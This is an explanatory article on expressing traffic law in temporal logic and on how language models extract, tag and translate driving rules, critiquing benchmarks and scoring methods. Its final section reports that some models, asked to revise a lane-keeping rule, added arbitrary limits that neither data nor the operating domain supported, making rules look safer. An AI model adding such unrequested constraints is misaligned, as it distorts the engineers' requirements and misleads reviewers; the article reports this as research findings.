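G((safe ∧ X ¬safe) → X(safe R[0,0.5) (acc ≤ 5.5) ∧ safe R[0.5,∞) (acc ≤ −4)))

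The release operator R keeps a duty in force until *safe* becomes true, or forever if it never does. For half a second after the gap becomes unsafe, the follower may accelerate at up to 5.5 m/s². After that, it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. This rule works well when another car cuts in, because it applies only to what the follower does after the gap becomes unsafe.

The full formula also limits how hard the lead car may brake. If the lead car exceeds that limit, the formula is false even if the follower did everything right. To assign blame, an investigator has to find out which comparison failed.

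Hekmatnejad and colleagues describe two cars that were too close together on a motorway, except at 5.4 seconds and from 5.7 to 5.8 seconds. Each time the gap becomes too short again, the formula gives the following car another half second to react. The car therefore doesn't have to brake until about 6.4 seconds, and small errors in the measured distance could delay this further.

They found that violations were infrequent overall for the traffic, vehicle parameters and reaction times they selected. *Specifying Safety of Autonomous Vehicles in Signal Temporal Logic* (Arechiga, 2019) develops a comparable set of STL contracts that prevent collisions if everyone complies. That condition is hard to meet on roads shared with human drivers, since many drivers on German motorways broke the safe-distance rule.

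### Finding dangerous situations with ISO 34502

The same logic can describe situations to look for. ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated driving systems in critical scenarios, has 24 scenarios for disturbances caused by other vehicles on motorways. They combine three types of road section, two behaviours of the tested vehicle (keeping or changing lane) and four behaviours of another vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, accelerating or decelerating).

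Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, wrote all 24 in STL. Traffic rules mostly use G, because drivers must always obey them, but a scenario only has to occur once, so these formulas rely on F and U. A much simplified cut-in is

G[0,0.6] ¬danger ∧ ¬samelane ∧ F(danger ∧ samelane ∧ ahead)

where *danger* means that the distance between the two cars is below the RSS distance. The first part requires 0.6 seconds of safety at the start. Without it, the researchers found, most of their formulas were trivially true of some traces, such as those that began in danger. They also used a program that generates examples satisfying a formula. It produced two cars far too distant to affect each other, which showed that an early definition of danger was too loose.

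The highD recordings contain 32,398 cases in which danger arose between two cars after a safe start. Formulas that followed the standard's wording matched 74.2% of them. The standard treats "acceleration" and "deceleration" as differences in speed between the two cars. Extending the formulas to include actual speeding up and slowing down raised the share to 93.5%, and loosening the conditions on the cars' positions raised it to 96.1%.

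These percentages measure how well the scenarios cover the researchers' own definition of danger, not whether that definition picks out the situations that lead to crashes. The researchers reported no false positives, but that result follows from the definition too, since every scenario formula includes it. The test covered only seven of the 24 scenarios, because highD has no merging or exit zones and the program could not handle three cars at once.

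### Who chooses the thresholds?

The researchers chose the numbers in all these studies, and their choices differ widely. The table applies them to the same two cars and includes a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h.

| Source of the numbers | Follower at 30 m/s, lead car at 25 m/s | Both at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Maierhofer and colleagues, motorway rules | 24.2 m | 11.1 m |
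| Worked example above | 32.2 m | 15.0 m |
| Half the speedometer reading | 54.0 m | 54.0 m |
| Reimann and colleagues, RSS | 70.6 m | 53.4 m |
| Hekmatnejad and colleagues, RSS | 118.5 m | 104.8 m |

A car following 40 metres behind in the first situation would pass the first two tests and fail the other three. American driver handbooks recommend a gap of two to four seconds, which is 60 to 120 metres at this speed.

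The motorway study has the smallest distances because it assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 10 m/s², which is optimistic for a human driver. A longer reaction time could only have raised the share of vehicles that broke the safe-distance rule above 37.1%. Reimann and colleagues chose their braking rate so that the result would roughly match the half-speedometer rule, so the two are close when both cars travel at the same speed.

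The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. In the worked example, the cars are 32.2 metres apart and would collide in 6.4 seconds if neither changed speed. But the follower travels 32.2 metres in 1.1 seconds, so the situation is harmless by time to collision and risky by following time. Reimann and colleagues compare counts of dangerous cut-ins from the highD recordings. Earlier researchers had found 144 when danger meant less than four seconds to a collision, and 7,219 when it meant a following time of less than two seconds. The extended RSS formulas gave 9,364, partly because they also count cars that move in behind. The stricter version, which counts only cars that move in ahead, gave 4,091.

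Some thresholds have less effect. When Reimann and colleagues required danger to last 0.6 seconds instead of an instant, the share of cases their extended formulas matched rose only from 96.1% to 96.8%. Repeating a check with several plausible values is an easy way to find out which thresholds are worth debating.

For the safe distance, some of those numbers describe the ego vehicle. A manufacturer can measure its reaction time and its braking on dry and wet roads. The stopping test in FMVSS No. 135 gives only a lower limit on braking, an average deceleration of about 5.5 m/s². If the follower in the worked example brakes at that rate and the lead car still brakes at 8 m/s², the required gap rises from 32.2 to about 58 metres.

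Tests of the ego vehicle cannot establish how hard the vehicle ahead might brake, so the requirement has to assume a rate. Assuming a higher rate protects against more situations but requires longer gaps, which other drivers may cut into. If each manufacturer chooses its own rate, two cars could follow at very different distances and both satisfy the same safe-distance formula.

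## Can language models find the driving requirements in legal text?

Large language models can find most of the provisions that apply to a driving scene, but usually only with help. In published tests, models given only a plain prompt matched provisions to the wrong scenes and gave numbers that the regulation did not contain. They did much better when researchers gave them a fixed vocabulary for describing scenes, or supplied each provision together with the tables it refers to. An engineer needs to know which provisions apply and what they require before writing a formula.

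### Why provisions are hard to find

Whether a provision applies depends on the scene. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a left turn, whose legality may depend on a signal, a road marking and a right-of-way rule at the same time. Keyword search is bad at finding the provisions that apply. A search for "work zone" may return general speed limits and miss the reduced limit for work zones.

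The way people write rules adds to the difficulty. One paragraph often holds several rules, or a rule with a list of exceptions. Ohio's driver handbook lists five exceptions to the rule that drivers must keep to the right half of the road. Handbooks also mix duties with advice. California's handbook warns that driving faster than 30 mph is unsafe for anyone who cannot see farther than 100 feet. This warning looks like a speed limit but is only advice.

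Other rules appear only in court decisions. *Layer-of-Thoughts Prompting (LoT)* (2024) describes a search of German judgments for rules about section 6 of the StVO, which covers driving past an obstacle in the road. A language model first lists keywords for filtering sentences from the judgments, then judges which remaining sentences state a norm, and finally checks that they concern section 6.

### Handbook rules by keyword

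In 2022 the survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* called language processing for traffic regulations "largely unexplored". That summer, in *Semi-Automated Synthesis of Driving Rules*, Ortiz Barbosa, Gilpin and Cardenas extracted rules from US and Australian state driver handbooks without a language model. Their program looked for sentences containing words such as "if", and later "crosswalk" or "stop line". It split each sentence into a condition and a result, then reduced each to a subject, verb and object.

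The program extracted 709 rules, although the tables add up to 708. Only 169 were usable without changes, and the researchers repaired the other 539 by hand. Some errors came from the PDF files, where "flashing" turned into "fl ashing". Other errors changed a rule's meaning. Under one handbook's rule, drivers who see an emergency vehicle while in an intersection should continue through the intersection. The program left out the emergency vehicle, so the extracted rule required anyone in an intersection to continue, regardless of what was in front of them.

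The program also missed rules in lists, including Ohio's five exceptions and Washington's default speed limits. Some of the rules it extracted correctly are not useful as requirements. For example, under one rule, a driver who blocks an intersection gets a ticket. The formula G(block → ticket) describes how the law is enforced but does not forbid the car from blocking the intersection.

### Matching provisions to scenes

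Jian and colleagues used a language model to decide which scenes each provision covers. They split four national traffic laws and one national standard from China into 310 provisions, each describing a single kind of scene.

They described the scenes with a taxonomy of 227 tags, which they built from three international standards. Each tag is a path from general to specific, such as /Road/Intersection/T-intersection. Other branches cover infrastructure, temporary traffic control, weather, other road users and digital messages. The researchers labelled every provision with its correct tags by hand. Then, for each pair of provision and tag, they asked a model whether the provision describes a scene that includes the tag.

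The researchers used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They left its parameters unchanged and trained a separate "anchor" for each tag. An anchor is a sequence of 20 vectors that act as artificial words and go into the prompt next to the question. Training adjusts the numbers in these vectors to make the model's answers match the labels. The researchers trained the anchors on four fifths of the provisions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with different splits so that every provision was tested once.

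Recall is the share of the correct tags that a method found, and precision is the share of the tags it returned that were correct. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. All the figures are averages, so the F1 in the last column can't be calculated exactly from the other two columns.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 |
| Prompting with the model's "thinking" mode on | 0.939 | 0.230 | 0.348 |
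| Fine-tuning on labelled provisions | 0.390 | 0.873 | 0.441 |
| Retrieving passages from a standard on scene categories | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 |
| Learned anchors | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 |

With plain prompting, the model found nearly all the correct tags, but about four in five of the tags it returned were wrong. It often inferred tags from what usually occurs together on real roads. For example, if a provision mentioned traffic lights, the model tended to add "intersection" or "crosswalk", even where the text named neither.

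The effect of a wrong tag depends on how the system uses the tags. Jian and colleagues' system selects a provision only if the scene has all of the provision's tags. If a red-light rule has the extra tag "crosswalk", the system leaves it out at any light without a crosswalk, and the car gets no instruction to stop there. In a system that selects a provision when any tag matches, the same mistake would select the red-light rule at crosswalks with no light. The planner would then have to filter out duties that do not apply, and might brake for no reason.

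A missing tag causes the opposite problem in Jian and colleagues' system. Without the tag "work zone", a reduced work-zone speed limit would apply on every road. The fine-tuned model would often make this mistake because it missed most of the correct tags.

The anchors raised F1 by 29.1 percentage points over the next best method, but about a quarter of the tags they produced were wrong, and one wrong tag is enough to hide a provision. Written definitions of each tag did almost as well, with an F1 of 0.764, but made the prompts about 17 times longer. An engineer might still prefer the definitions, because a lawyer can read and correct them but not a string of vectors. A single anchor shared by all the tags scored only 0.260, so most of the gain seems to come from explaining each tag separately.

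It is unclear how far these results carry over to other countries' laws or other models. The anchors were learned from provisions in the same five documents as the test provisions, and a larger model might need less help.

### From provisions to requirements

The second half of the task is to work out what the selected provisions require. The researchers used OnSite, a Chinese collection of 5,897 recorded traffic scenarios. They cut the scenarios into 104,608 segments and merged those with identical tags, which left 896 combinations of tags. For each combination, they wrote by hand what a vehicle must do (mandatory behaviour) and must not do (prohibitive behaviour).

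The model then read the selected provisions and sorted their contents into the same two groups, using signal words such as "should" and "not allowed". This suits Chinese statutes, where the word often translated as "should" imposes a duty. The same instruction would turn advice in the UK Highway Code into duties, as Warwick's structured English did.

| Word-overlap score (F1) | Plain prompting | Best other method | Taxonomy method |
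|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory behaviour | 0.234 | 0.364 | 0.733 |
| Prohibitive behaviour | 0.152 | 0.390 | 0.772 |

The gains over the best other method are large, at 36.9 and 38.2 percentage points, but the score only measures how many words the model's answer shares with the reference answer. Suppose the reference is "do not overtake on the right" and the model writes "do overtake on the right". All five of its words are among the six in the reference, so the answer scores 0.91 even though it says to do what the law forbids. Scoring the two groups separately helps somewhat, because a ban listed among the duties counts against the model. It does not help when the model drops a "not" inside a condition or writes 50 km/h instead of 30 km/h.

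Jian and colleagues also reported a score for pairs of neighbouring words, and their method scored 0.592 and 0.675. In the overtaking example, this score falls to 0.67, so it is more sensitive to a lost "not", but 0.67 is still high for such an error. None of the scores measures how many of the 896 answers a lawyer would accept. The scenes were also already tagged, so the test leaves out mistakes by cameras and other sensors.

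Qwen3-8B did badly on the scenes with plain prompting but well on questions from the Chinese driving-licence exam. The exam questions closely follow the wording of the law, whereas a scene is only a list of features. This is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks such as *DriveQA* (2025), which includes 26,000 text questions based on US state driving manuals. A model could answer most of them correctly and still fail to identify which rule applies in a given driving situation.

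### A legal map and a field test

Jian and colleagues applied the method in two further settings. First, they attached requirements to more than 1,500 km of roads in OpenStreetMap, a free online map, across nine areas of the US and China where robotaxis operate. Each stretch of road has a list of what a vehicle must and must not do there. Because the language model runs in advance, people can check the results before any car uses them. For US rules, however, the study lists state driver handbooks as its data sources instead of statutes.

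The second setting was a national competition in China with 20 automated driving systems. Each vehicle drove on real roads with virtual traffic, through 15 situations designed to provoke violations. An onboard monitor compared the vehicle's path with the requirements for the scene. More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at marked crosswalks. Of the 20 systems, 85% made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, such as crossing double solid yellow lines.

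Experts confirmed the monitor's results, which is better evidence than the word-overlap scores because it concerns verdicts on actual driving. But the 15 planned situations involve only a small part of the 310 provisions, and they are weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on an ordinary journey.

### Giving the law to a driving model

Another approach is to look up the law during the drive. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program selects passages from a set of documents and adds them to the language model's prompt. *Driving with Regulation* (2024) describes such a system for Boston. The system searches city regulations, the Massachusetts driver handbook and court cases, then assesses separately whether an action is legal and whether it is safe.

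The researchers tested 76 combinations of a scene and an action. The model judged 82% of them correctly without the legal texts and 100% with them. In one scene, a school bus has stopped on the other side of a divided road. The handbook allows drivers to pass, but without the texts the model judged passing to be illegal. The researchers had based the scenes on Boston's regulations and driving manual, so the answers were likely to be in the documents. The system also got 32 of 35 real scenes from Boston and Singapore right. The researchers chose these scenes because traffic rules mattered in them.

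The system also ran in a car near the UCLA campus, using California rules and with a human driver in control. It took an average of 2 seconds to give a verdict with an explanation, and 0.67 seconds to give one with only the rule numbers. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres in 2 seconds and 9 metres in 0.67 seconds. The researchers therefore propose using the system for decisions made about once a second, such as whether to turn, and leaving steering and braking to faster software.

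Some systems use the retrieved law to restrict what the planner may choose. Manas and colleagues describe one that removes illegal manoeuvres from the planner's options, so a no-passing zone disables overtaking. *MILD* (2026) keeps traffic rules for each jurisdiction in a store that engineers can update without retraining the model, and requires the model to record which clauses it used. A separate check then compares the decision with the same retrieved clauses. If the search misses a clause, that clause affects neither the decision nor the check, and the record still looks complete.

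### Regulations with tables

Vehicle standards raise another problem, because their numbers are often in a table several pages from the text that uses them. Zolfaghari, Petrovic and colleagues studied this in *Think Inside the Chunk* (2026), using UN Regulation No. 152 on automatic emergency braking. They asked models to write out the tests that the regulation requires and compared the results with 59 tests they had compiled by hand.

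The models reproduced the wording well but often got the numbers wrong or confused laden cars with unladen ones. Either error can change the result of a test. An unladen car that approaches a stationary car at 42 km/h must avoid hitting it, while a laden one may hit it at up to 10 km/h. A standard measure of text similarity gave such faulty tests scores close to 1.0, so Zolfaghari and colleagues compared the numbers and load conditions separately and deducted points for each mismatch. The same correction would make the Chinese results easier to interpret.

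Their own retrieval program follows each paragraph's references, attaches the paragraphs and tables it finds, and rejoins tables split by page breaks. The table below gives F1 scores, in percent, for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| What the model received | Tests with a stationary car | Tests with a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation text | 22 | 100 |
| Passages from ordinary retrieval | 8 | 92 |
| Passages with their references attached | 77 | 100 |

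The model did worse with ordinary retrieval than with none, probably because fragments of a table misled it. The pedestrian tests were easier because the regulation puts them in one section with its own table. GPT-4o got them right even without the text, presumably from memory, but relying on memory would stop working once the regulation changed. Models sometimes misread a number even when the right table was in the prompt. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

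A Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard has a similar structure, with numbered paragraphs, test conditions and tables, so the same mistakes are likely there. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes how a model turned 100 NHTSA crash records into simulated scenes. The researchers chose the traffic rules themselves from California's handbook and checked them against the state's vehicle code.

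ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to use a language model, Google's Gemini, to draft regulations. It quoted the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, as saying, "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ." A carelessly drafted rule would be harder for a person or a model to turn into a requirement.

### Specifications from software documents

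Engineers also need requirements from technical documents, which are usually more explicit than law. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Formal Specifications from Documents Using LLMs for Automated Testing*, used 37 documents about two drone control programs and Autoware, an open-source automated driving system. Two experts wrote temporal logic specifications for these documents and kept the 603 they agreed on.

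The researchers first asked each model to read a document and write all the specifications at once. They then split the task into two steps, in which the model picked out the sentences that contain a requirement and then converted each one into a formula.

| Model | Specifications found in one step | In two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.7% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 45.4% | 63.3% |

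These figures, which Li and colleagues call accuracy, are the share of the experts' specifications that a model found. The figures combine three runs per document, so a single run would probably find fewer specifications. Between 14.5% and 22.4% of the formulas from the two-step method were wrong. All three models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

Splitting the task into two steps helped most with long documents. One drone document contains 44 specifications. No model found more than 15 of them in one step, but Llama found 39 in two steps. The five Autoware documents contain 51 specifications in total. Claude found 33 of them in one step and 44 in two steps, along with 10 wrong formulas.

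The models often oversimplified, writing many simple limits, such as G(distance ≤ max), and leaving out more complicated behaviour. People make this mistake too. *AutoMT* (2025) describes a program that uses a language model to turn traffic rules into tests, and the program's prompt includes an example written by the researchers. The example's rule is to stop at a steady red light before the crosswalk or intersection, but its expected behaviour is only to "slow down", so a car that slowed and then ran the light would pass the test.

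The models also invented details. One drone document mentions a setting that controls which way the drone faces while following another vehicle, but doesn't list the setting's values. A model wrote formulas for the values 0 and 1 and guessed what they meant. It guessed correctly that 1 makes the drone face the lead vehicle, but it used 0 for facing the same way as that vehicle, when the real software uses 2.

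Details that a language model adds to a rule can be correct. *TARGET* (2023) gives the example of a rule about a street that ends at a through street. GPT-4 correctly inferred that this means a T-intersection, which is useful for building a test. But Qwen3-8B also added crosswalks to rules about traffic lights that didn't mention them, so a reviewer has to compare each addition with the source.

The two-step method makes it easier to compare each formula with its source because every formula comes with the sentence it is based on. A reviewer can see at once if the formula contains a number that the sentence does not. Omissions are harder to catch because a sentence the model missed in the first step produces no formula to review, so someone has to read the whole document to find it.

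## Can language models write correct formulas?

Language models can nearly always write a well-formed formula, but it often doesn't mean the same thing as the requirement. In tests of *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a translation system that forces a model to follow LTL's grammar, 93.7% of the formulas were well formed, but only 27.8% had the same meaning as the reference formula. Newer general-purpose models have scored much higher on other tests.

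### Kinds of error and how to find them

The red-light rule, G(red → ¬cross), is enough to show the three kinds of translation error.

| Error | Example | Automatic check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill-formed formula | G(red → ¬) | A parser | Anything to do with meaning |
| Wrong meaning | G(red ∧ ¬cross), which requires the light to stay red forever | Comparison with a trusted formula | Mistakes in the trusted formula |
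| Wrong or invented proposition | G(red → ¬enter), or G(red_lamp → ¬cross) | A list of permitted propositions | A permitted proposition in the wrong place, such as *enter* |

Two formulas are equivalent if exactly the same traces satisfy them. To test this, a program such as Spot converts each formula into an automaton, a diagram of states that accepts or rejects traces, and searches for a trace that only one of them accepts. It would find no such trace for G(red → ¬cross) and ¬F(red ∧ cross), which are equivalent although they look different.

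Equivalence checking works well for benchmarks, which come with reference formulas, but an engineer translating a new law has no reference formula to check against. The check also fails if two correct formulas use different names for the same proposition, which is one reason *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses other language models as judges.

Some checks need no reference formula. A program can test whether at least one trace satisfies the formula and at least one violates it. The program in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also rejects speed or acceleration thresholds that no car could reach. It sends each error back to the model, which has up to three attempts to correct it. The system produced valid scenarios from ordinary descriptions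 for 11 of the 16 NHTSA pre-crash types that the public data could express.

A formula with the wrong meaning is the most dangerous error because no later step will reveal it. The 2026 survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* warns that a model checker using a wrong formula can report "no violation found" for an unsafe plan.

### Early results on German traffic rules

In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) made an early attempt to use language models to translate traffic law into metric temporal logic. They compiled 50 rules, mainly from the German StVO and the Vienna Convention, and wrote a reference formula for each.

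Their prompt explains the permitted operators and gives two worked examples that show how to match each phrase of the rule to a proposition, decide whether the rule has a condition and therefore needs an implication, and then add the temporal operator. The researchers also supplied a list of permitted propositions and used a parser to check the grammar. They ran the prompt five times for each rule, kept the most common answer and checked it by hand.

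| Model | Correct with reasoning in the examples | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.9% | 43.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.7% | 39.6% |
| StarCoder | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| Falcon-7b | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Bloomz | 22.9% | 10.4% |

The percentages are consistent with a total of 48 rules, so GPT-4 probably got 35 right. All these models date from 2022 or 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

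GPT-4 made no grammatical errors. Its most common mistake was using the wrong logical connective, and the second most common was using the wrong proposition. For example, one rule begins "At roundabouts and crossroads", which readers take to mean either one. A literal translation, at_roundabout ∧ at_crossroad, is never true, so the rule would never apply. Only the two GPT models translated this "and" as "or".

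The reference formula for this rule also has a fault. The rule requires the ego vehicle to give way to certain pedestrians and cyclists unless traffic sign 205 indicates otherwise, so the formula removes that duty wherever the vehicle faces the sign. But sign 205 is Germany's give-way sign, so a model would score a point for reproducing a formula that excuses the vehicle from giving way there.

The researchers had also replaced some vague wording before giving it to the models. Section 3(1) of the StVO allows drivers to go only as fast as they can while keeping constant control of the vehicle. The simplified rule requires the car to stay below a maximum speed, so a car just under that speed on black ice would comply.

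### Newer models and harder formulas

In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on 1,475 formulas, most of them randomly generated. They turned each formula into English with fixed templates, then had three language models rephrase the result. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 69.0% of the sentences correctly and GPT-5.5 66.7%.

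Accuracy fell as formulas became larger or had more nested temporal operators. Some had 80 symbols and operators nested nine deep, which is far more complicated than the stop-sign or red-light rule. The scores may therefore underestimate accuracy on simple traffic rules.

They may also be too optimistic, because the sentences used placeholders such as "prop_1". When the researchers replaced these with coloured regions that a robot had to visit or avoid, Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 48.4%. A model translating traffic rules also has to work out which proposition each phrase refers to.

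Some apparent mistakes by the models came from bad test sentences. The researchers inspected sentences that every model got wrong and rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about 10 percentage points.

Models also struggle with delays that a requirement only implies. For one aerospace requirement in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o wrote a formula of the form G(mode → output), which wrongly requires the output at the moment the system enters the mode. GPT-4o, an older model, got 49 of 112 such requirements right. A traffic rule translated this way would require a car to respond to a hazard instantly.

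### Repairing a formula with counterexamples

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, compare each draft with safety rules that someone has already written in LTL. Their system, AutoSafeLTL, works as follows:

1. A small language model, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-3-8B, turns a driving task into a draft formula.
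2. GPT-4 replaces the draft's propositions with the closest matches from the safety rules, and a program checks the operators and brackets.
3. A language-inclusion check tests whether every trace that satisfies the draft also satisfies the safety rules.
4. If the draft fails, the check returns a counterexample, which is a trace that the draft allows but a safety rule forbids.
5. GPT-4 explains the counterexample, and the small model rewrites the draft. The process then repeats, up to a maximum number of rounds.

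For example, suppose the task is "drive to the target", the draft is F target, and the safety rule is G(red → ¬cross). The draft fails because a car could satisfy it and still run a red light on the way. The formula F target ∧ G(red → ¬cross) passes.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 300 navigation tasks. Depending on the model, 98% to 100% of first drafts violated the safety rules, and none did after the repair loop. The first drafts probably failed because the instructions left out the safety rules. For example, F target is a reasonable translation of "drive to the target", but it fails because the instruction doesn't mention red lights.

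The 0% follows from the design, since the system outputs only formulas that pass the check. It does not measure whether the safety rules are right. If an engineer supplied the faulty stop-sign rule G(stop_sign → F stop), a draft that lets a car run the sign and stop a mile later would pass. A draft that contradicts itself would also pass, because no trace satisfies it, so there is no counterexample.

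The "safety constraint" in the paper's example describes a route, not a traffic law. One part of it requires that driving straight for a kilometre leads to the destination.

The example also shows how a repair can lose part of the task. The instruction tells the driver to go straight for 200 metres first, and an early draft includes F straight_200m. The final formula contains this instead:

F straight_200m ∨ G ¬straight_200m

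The car must either go straight for 200 metres at some point or never do so. Every possible drive satisfies this requirement, so the instruction no longer has any effect. In a separate test of 1,000 tasks, Li and colleagues found that the share of formulas that kept the user's intent fell from 94.7% to 91.1% over three stages of fine-tuning. They explain that the later stages put more weight on complying with the safety rules.

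### Comparing several drafts

*NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) compares draft formulas with one another, which requires neither a reference formula nor a set of safety rules. Its system, NeuroSTAR, gets four drafts in LTLf, the version of LTL for finite traces. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 each write two, one at a low randomness setting and one at a high setting.

A program rejects drafts that have bad grammar or use unlisted propositions. It converts the others into automata and finds short traces that some drafts allow and others forbid. Kimi K2.5 then judges whether the original text is meant to allow each trace, and the models revise their drafts based on these judgments. The researchers expect this to work because judging one concrete drive is easier than writing a whole formula. The process stops once the drafts are close enough in meaning.

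NeuroSTAR scored 96.4% and 100% on two benchmarks from which the researchers had removed ambiguous sentences. The same models scored 93.4% and 97.4% with an ordinary five-example prompt, so most of the success came from the models. On four less strictly cleaned benchmarks, the effect of NeuroSTAR's extra steps ranged from a loss of 0.7 percentage points to a gain of 5.4.

The cleaning revealed that 76% of the test questions in one benchmark also appeared in the training data, so earlier results may reflect memorised answers.

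Saha and colleagues then used 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, averaging 273 words each, compared with nine words per requirement in a benchmark of robot instructions. The four initial drafts all had the same meaning for 86.7% of the robot instructions but only 25.0% of the Virginia sections. After revision, the drafts converged for 107 of the Virginia sections, although one of the resulting formulas was trivially true.

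The researchers had no reference formulas for these sections. For each of the other 106, they took one of the shortest traces that violated the formula and judged whether it also broke the law. For 89 sections, or about 84%, the majority agreed that it did.

The test shows only that the formula was right to reject one trace, so the 84% result does not measure accuracy. For example, section 46.2-868.1 lists several forms of aggressive driving, such as speeding and following too closely. NeuroSTAR translated it as G ¬ego_aggressive_driving. Any trace that violates this formula includes aggressive driving, so the formula should easily pass the test, but it gives a monitor no way to recognise aggressive driving.

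This happened because the list of permitted propositions had no entries for the separate offences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written the list of 352 propositions from the text of the code. The list also lacked many distances and speeds, so the formulas often omitted them. Saha and colleagues consider missing propositions the main limitation of their results on driving law.

### A pull-over rule with no deadline

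Section 46.2-829 of the Virginia code requires drivers to make way for an emergency vehicle that is using its siren and lights. They must pull over to the edge of the road "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit" and stay there until it has passed. Saha and colleagues present NeuroSTAR's formula for this section as an example of the system's strengths. Without the exception for police directions and the duty to stay at the edge, it is

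G(siren → F edge)

where *siren* means that such a vehicle is approaching, and *edge* means that the ego vehicle has stopped at the edge of the road, clear of any intersection. The formula looks right, but like G(stop_sign → F stop) it sets no deadline, so a car can ignore the ambulance and park at the roadside later.

Another engineer might write

G(siren → (siren U (siren ∧ edge)))

which requires the car to reach the edge while the ambulance is still approaching. In the trace below, the ambulance approaches at steps 1 and 2 and has passed by step 3. The car stops only at step 4.

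| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| siren | false | true | true | false | false |
| edge | false | false | false | false | true |
| siren → F edge | true | true | true | true | true |
| siren → (siren U (siren ∧ edge)) | true | **false** | **false** | true | true |

NeuroSTAR's full formula accepts this drive as well, because the duty to stay at the edge ends once the ambulance has passed.

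An equivalence check would find a trace like this one automatically, but it would not show which formula is right. The second formula is also faulty, because a driver violates it if the ambulance turns into a side street after one second, before the driver has time to pull over.

Example traces can expose the missing deadline in G(siren → F edge) even without a second formula, provided that the reviewer sees traces the formula accepts, such as one in which the car parks at the edge only after the ambulance has gone. The shortest trace that violates the formula has only one step, in which the ambulance is approaching and the car is not at the edge. A reviewer might call that a violation or object that the driver had no time to react, but neither answer would reveal the missing deadline.

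Translating the formula back into English would help here too. Fixed templates would give something like "always, if an emergency vehicle is approaching, then eventually the car is stopped at the edge of the road", and a reader could easily see that "eventually" doesn't match the statute's "as quickly as". A language model writing without a template might produce "the car pulls over for emergency vehicles", which would hide the mistake. Bayat and colleagues use templates and ask the user to approve the English sentence before their system acts on the formula.

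*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) automates the comparison. The method translates a formula into ordinary language and back into logic, then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. In the ambulance example, "eventually" would probably become F again, so the formulas would match even though both were wrong. The paper therefore describes agreement as "necessary but not sufficient".

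### German court decisions in Prolog

*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested one model, GPT-4.1, on translating 20 traffic rules into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules. The traffic rules came from German court decisions about solid white lines.

Their prompt has four stages. The model first identifies who must or must not do what, and under which conditions. It then describes the scene, including facts implicit in the rule, such as that the line separates opposing lanes. Next it writes the Prolog rule with a short explanation, and finally puts everything into a standard format.

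The model got 15 of the 20 rules right with the four-stage prompt. It got 12 right when it translated the rules directly with 19 examples, and 11 when people had first rewritten the rules in more controlled English. A lead of three rules out of 20 is weak evidence that the four stages help. The four-stage prompt also failed on two rules the model had translated correctly from controlled English.

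One of the harder rules forbids drivers to begin overtaking if the lane is so narrow that they would have to cross the line. None of the three methods expressed this connection correctly. Another rule allows a pedestrian to trust that no vehicle is coming from the left in the oncoming lane. All three methods failed here too, perhaps because this rule, unlike most traffic rules, describes what someone may expect rather than what they must do.

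Prolog has no built-in temporal operators, and the model tended to turn rules such as "Stop until the light turns green" into permanent bans. LTL's weak until operator (W) would solve this problem. Switching to LTL would not fix vague terms, though, because the model often wrote propositions such as *safe_distance* without specifying a distance in metres.

### Changing a rule to fit test results

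Engineers can also use language models to revise an existing rule. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that predict whether a simulated car will stay in its lane. The rules compare quantities such as speed and distance with thresholds, and their grammar has no temporal operators.

The researchers started with a rule that made the wrong prediction in 27 of 198 simulated runs. For each wrong prediction, a program looked for the smallest change to the inputs that reversed the outcome. A language model then received the evidence and the grammar and proposed a revised rule. The study compared eight model variants, including versions of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek, Qwen3 Max and Gemini.

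Every model produced a rule that matched all 198 runs. But experts also scored whether the conditions in each rule had a proper basis, and those scores ranged from 0.2 to 1.0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest on this measure but got the top score of 1.0 for the clarity of its explanation, so a reviewer who relied on the explanations could have chosen the worst rule.

Some models added limits that neither the data nor the operational design domain supported. For example, a model might change 0 < x to 0 < x < 8. The upper limit is arbitrary, though the stricter rule looks safer. The perfect match is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers revised and tested the rules on the same 198 runs.

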